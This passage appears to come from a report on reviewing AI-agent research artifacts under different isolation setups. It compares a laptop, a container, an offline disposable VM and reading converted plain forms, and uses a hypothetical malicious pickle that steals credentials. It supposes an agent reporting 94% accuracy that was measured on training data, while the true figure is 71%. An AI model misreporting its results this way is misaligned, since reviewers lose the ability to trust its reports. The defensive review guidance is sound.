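| Undefined | 4 | The repository contained no software to build |

The 18 warnings in 44 attempts (41%) give a rough idea of how often isolation can limit a review. The missing items included graphics cards, commercial licences, large databases and paid API keys. A container without a network would probably have produced more warnings, since Runabilly downloads packages as it works. The figure comes from one conference on bioinformatics, a field that depends on large datasets, so it may be lower for ordinary software.

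Of the 15 conference reviewers who used the AI's results, nine said they always double-checked them. In the same survey, nine reviewers said they had tested at least some builds by hand. Double-checking is sensible, but it also needs a disposable environment, because Runabilly's container does not protect reviewers who build the software on their own computers.

Anyone copying Runabilly's design should keep the AI model's API key outside the container, because the project's code could steal a key stored inside. The agent can run outside and send commands in, but the machine it runs on must then treat everything that comes back as untrusted.

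AI reviewers can read far more code than people can and are easy to give a fresh environment for each artifact, but people are better placed to decide which risks to accept. A reasonable approach is to have a model without a shell read all the plain forms and flag suspicious lines, then have a person read those lines and decide whether to run anything.

### The example folder in four setups

Suppose the notebook in the classifier folder from the start of this report shows an accuracy of 94%. Suppose also that the weights file is a pickle that, when loaded without restrictions, searches for credentials and sends them to a stranger, and that the package's loading script turns those restrictions off.

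If a reviewer installs the package and runs the loading script on their own laptop, the hidden malicious code takes the passwords and keys it can find, then the model loads normally. The reviewer can test the model on any data, but the malicious code can change the results, and the laptop can no longer be trusted.

A reviewer who opens untrusted files in a container may give it a network connection and a cloud key so that it can download test data. Code hidden in those files can't read the private files on the reviewer's laptop unless it escapes the container or the reviewer has shared them, but it can steal the key. The damage then depends on what else the key opens. If it opens all of a company's storage, the theft exposes data more valuable than the laptop files the container protected.

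The reviewer sets up **a disposable virtual machine without a network** and copies in the folder, the packages it needs and 1,000 texts that the agent has never seen. The hidden code still runs, but it has no credentials to find and no network connection to use. The reviewer then compares the virtual machine's 1,000 predictions with the correct labels on the laptop. If 710 are right, the accuracy is 71%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the agent's figure of 94% is wrong for this kind of text.

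**Reading only the plain forms.** The converter rejects the pickle because the file calls a forbidden function, so the reviewer asks for safetensors. The escaped source code shows that the loading script turned off the restrictions, and the notebook's code may show that the agent measured accuracy on its training data. The reviewer now has good reasons to doubt the 94% accuracy but no way to find out the true figure.

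| Setup | What it protects | What the reviewer can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Own laptop | Nothing the reviewer's account can reach | Little, but malicious code can falsify anything the laptop shows |
| Container with credentials | Laptop files outside the container, unless code escapes | Little, except what needs hardware or data the container lacks |
| Disposable virtual machine without a network | The laptop, its credentials and other machines, unless code escapes | How the model works with online services, or at full speed on a graphics card |
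| Plain forms only | Everything, unless the converter's environment or the program reading its output has a flaw | Real accuracy, speed and any fault that appears only when the code runs |

For this folder, the reviewer should start with the plain forms and then use the virtual machine. They will also learn from the package's settings which packages to download before they disconnect. The container with credentials is more convenient, but it would reveal hardly anything about this classifier that the virtual machine would not.

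If the test texts in the virtual machine are confidential, such as patients' records, the predictions could leak some of their contents. With two possible labels, 1,000 predictions can hold 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. This matters if the agent or another outsider will see the predictions. To prevent that, the reviewer can send them to a second isolated machine, which holds the correct labels and releases only the accuracy, rounded to a whole percentage.
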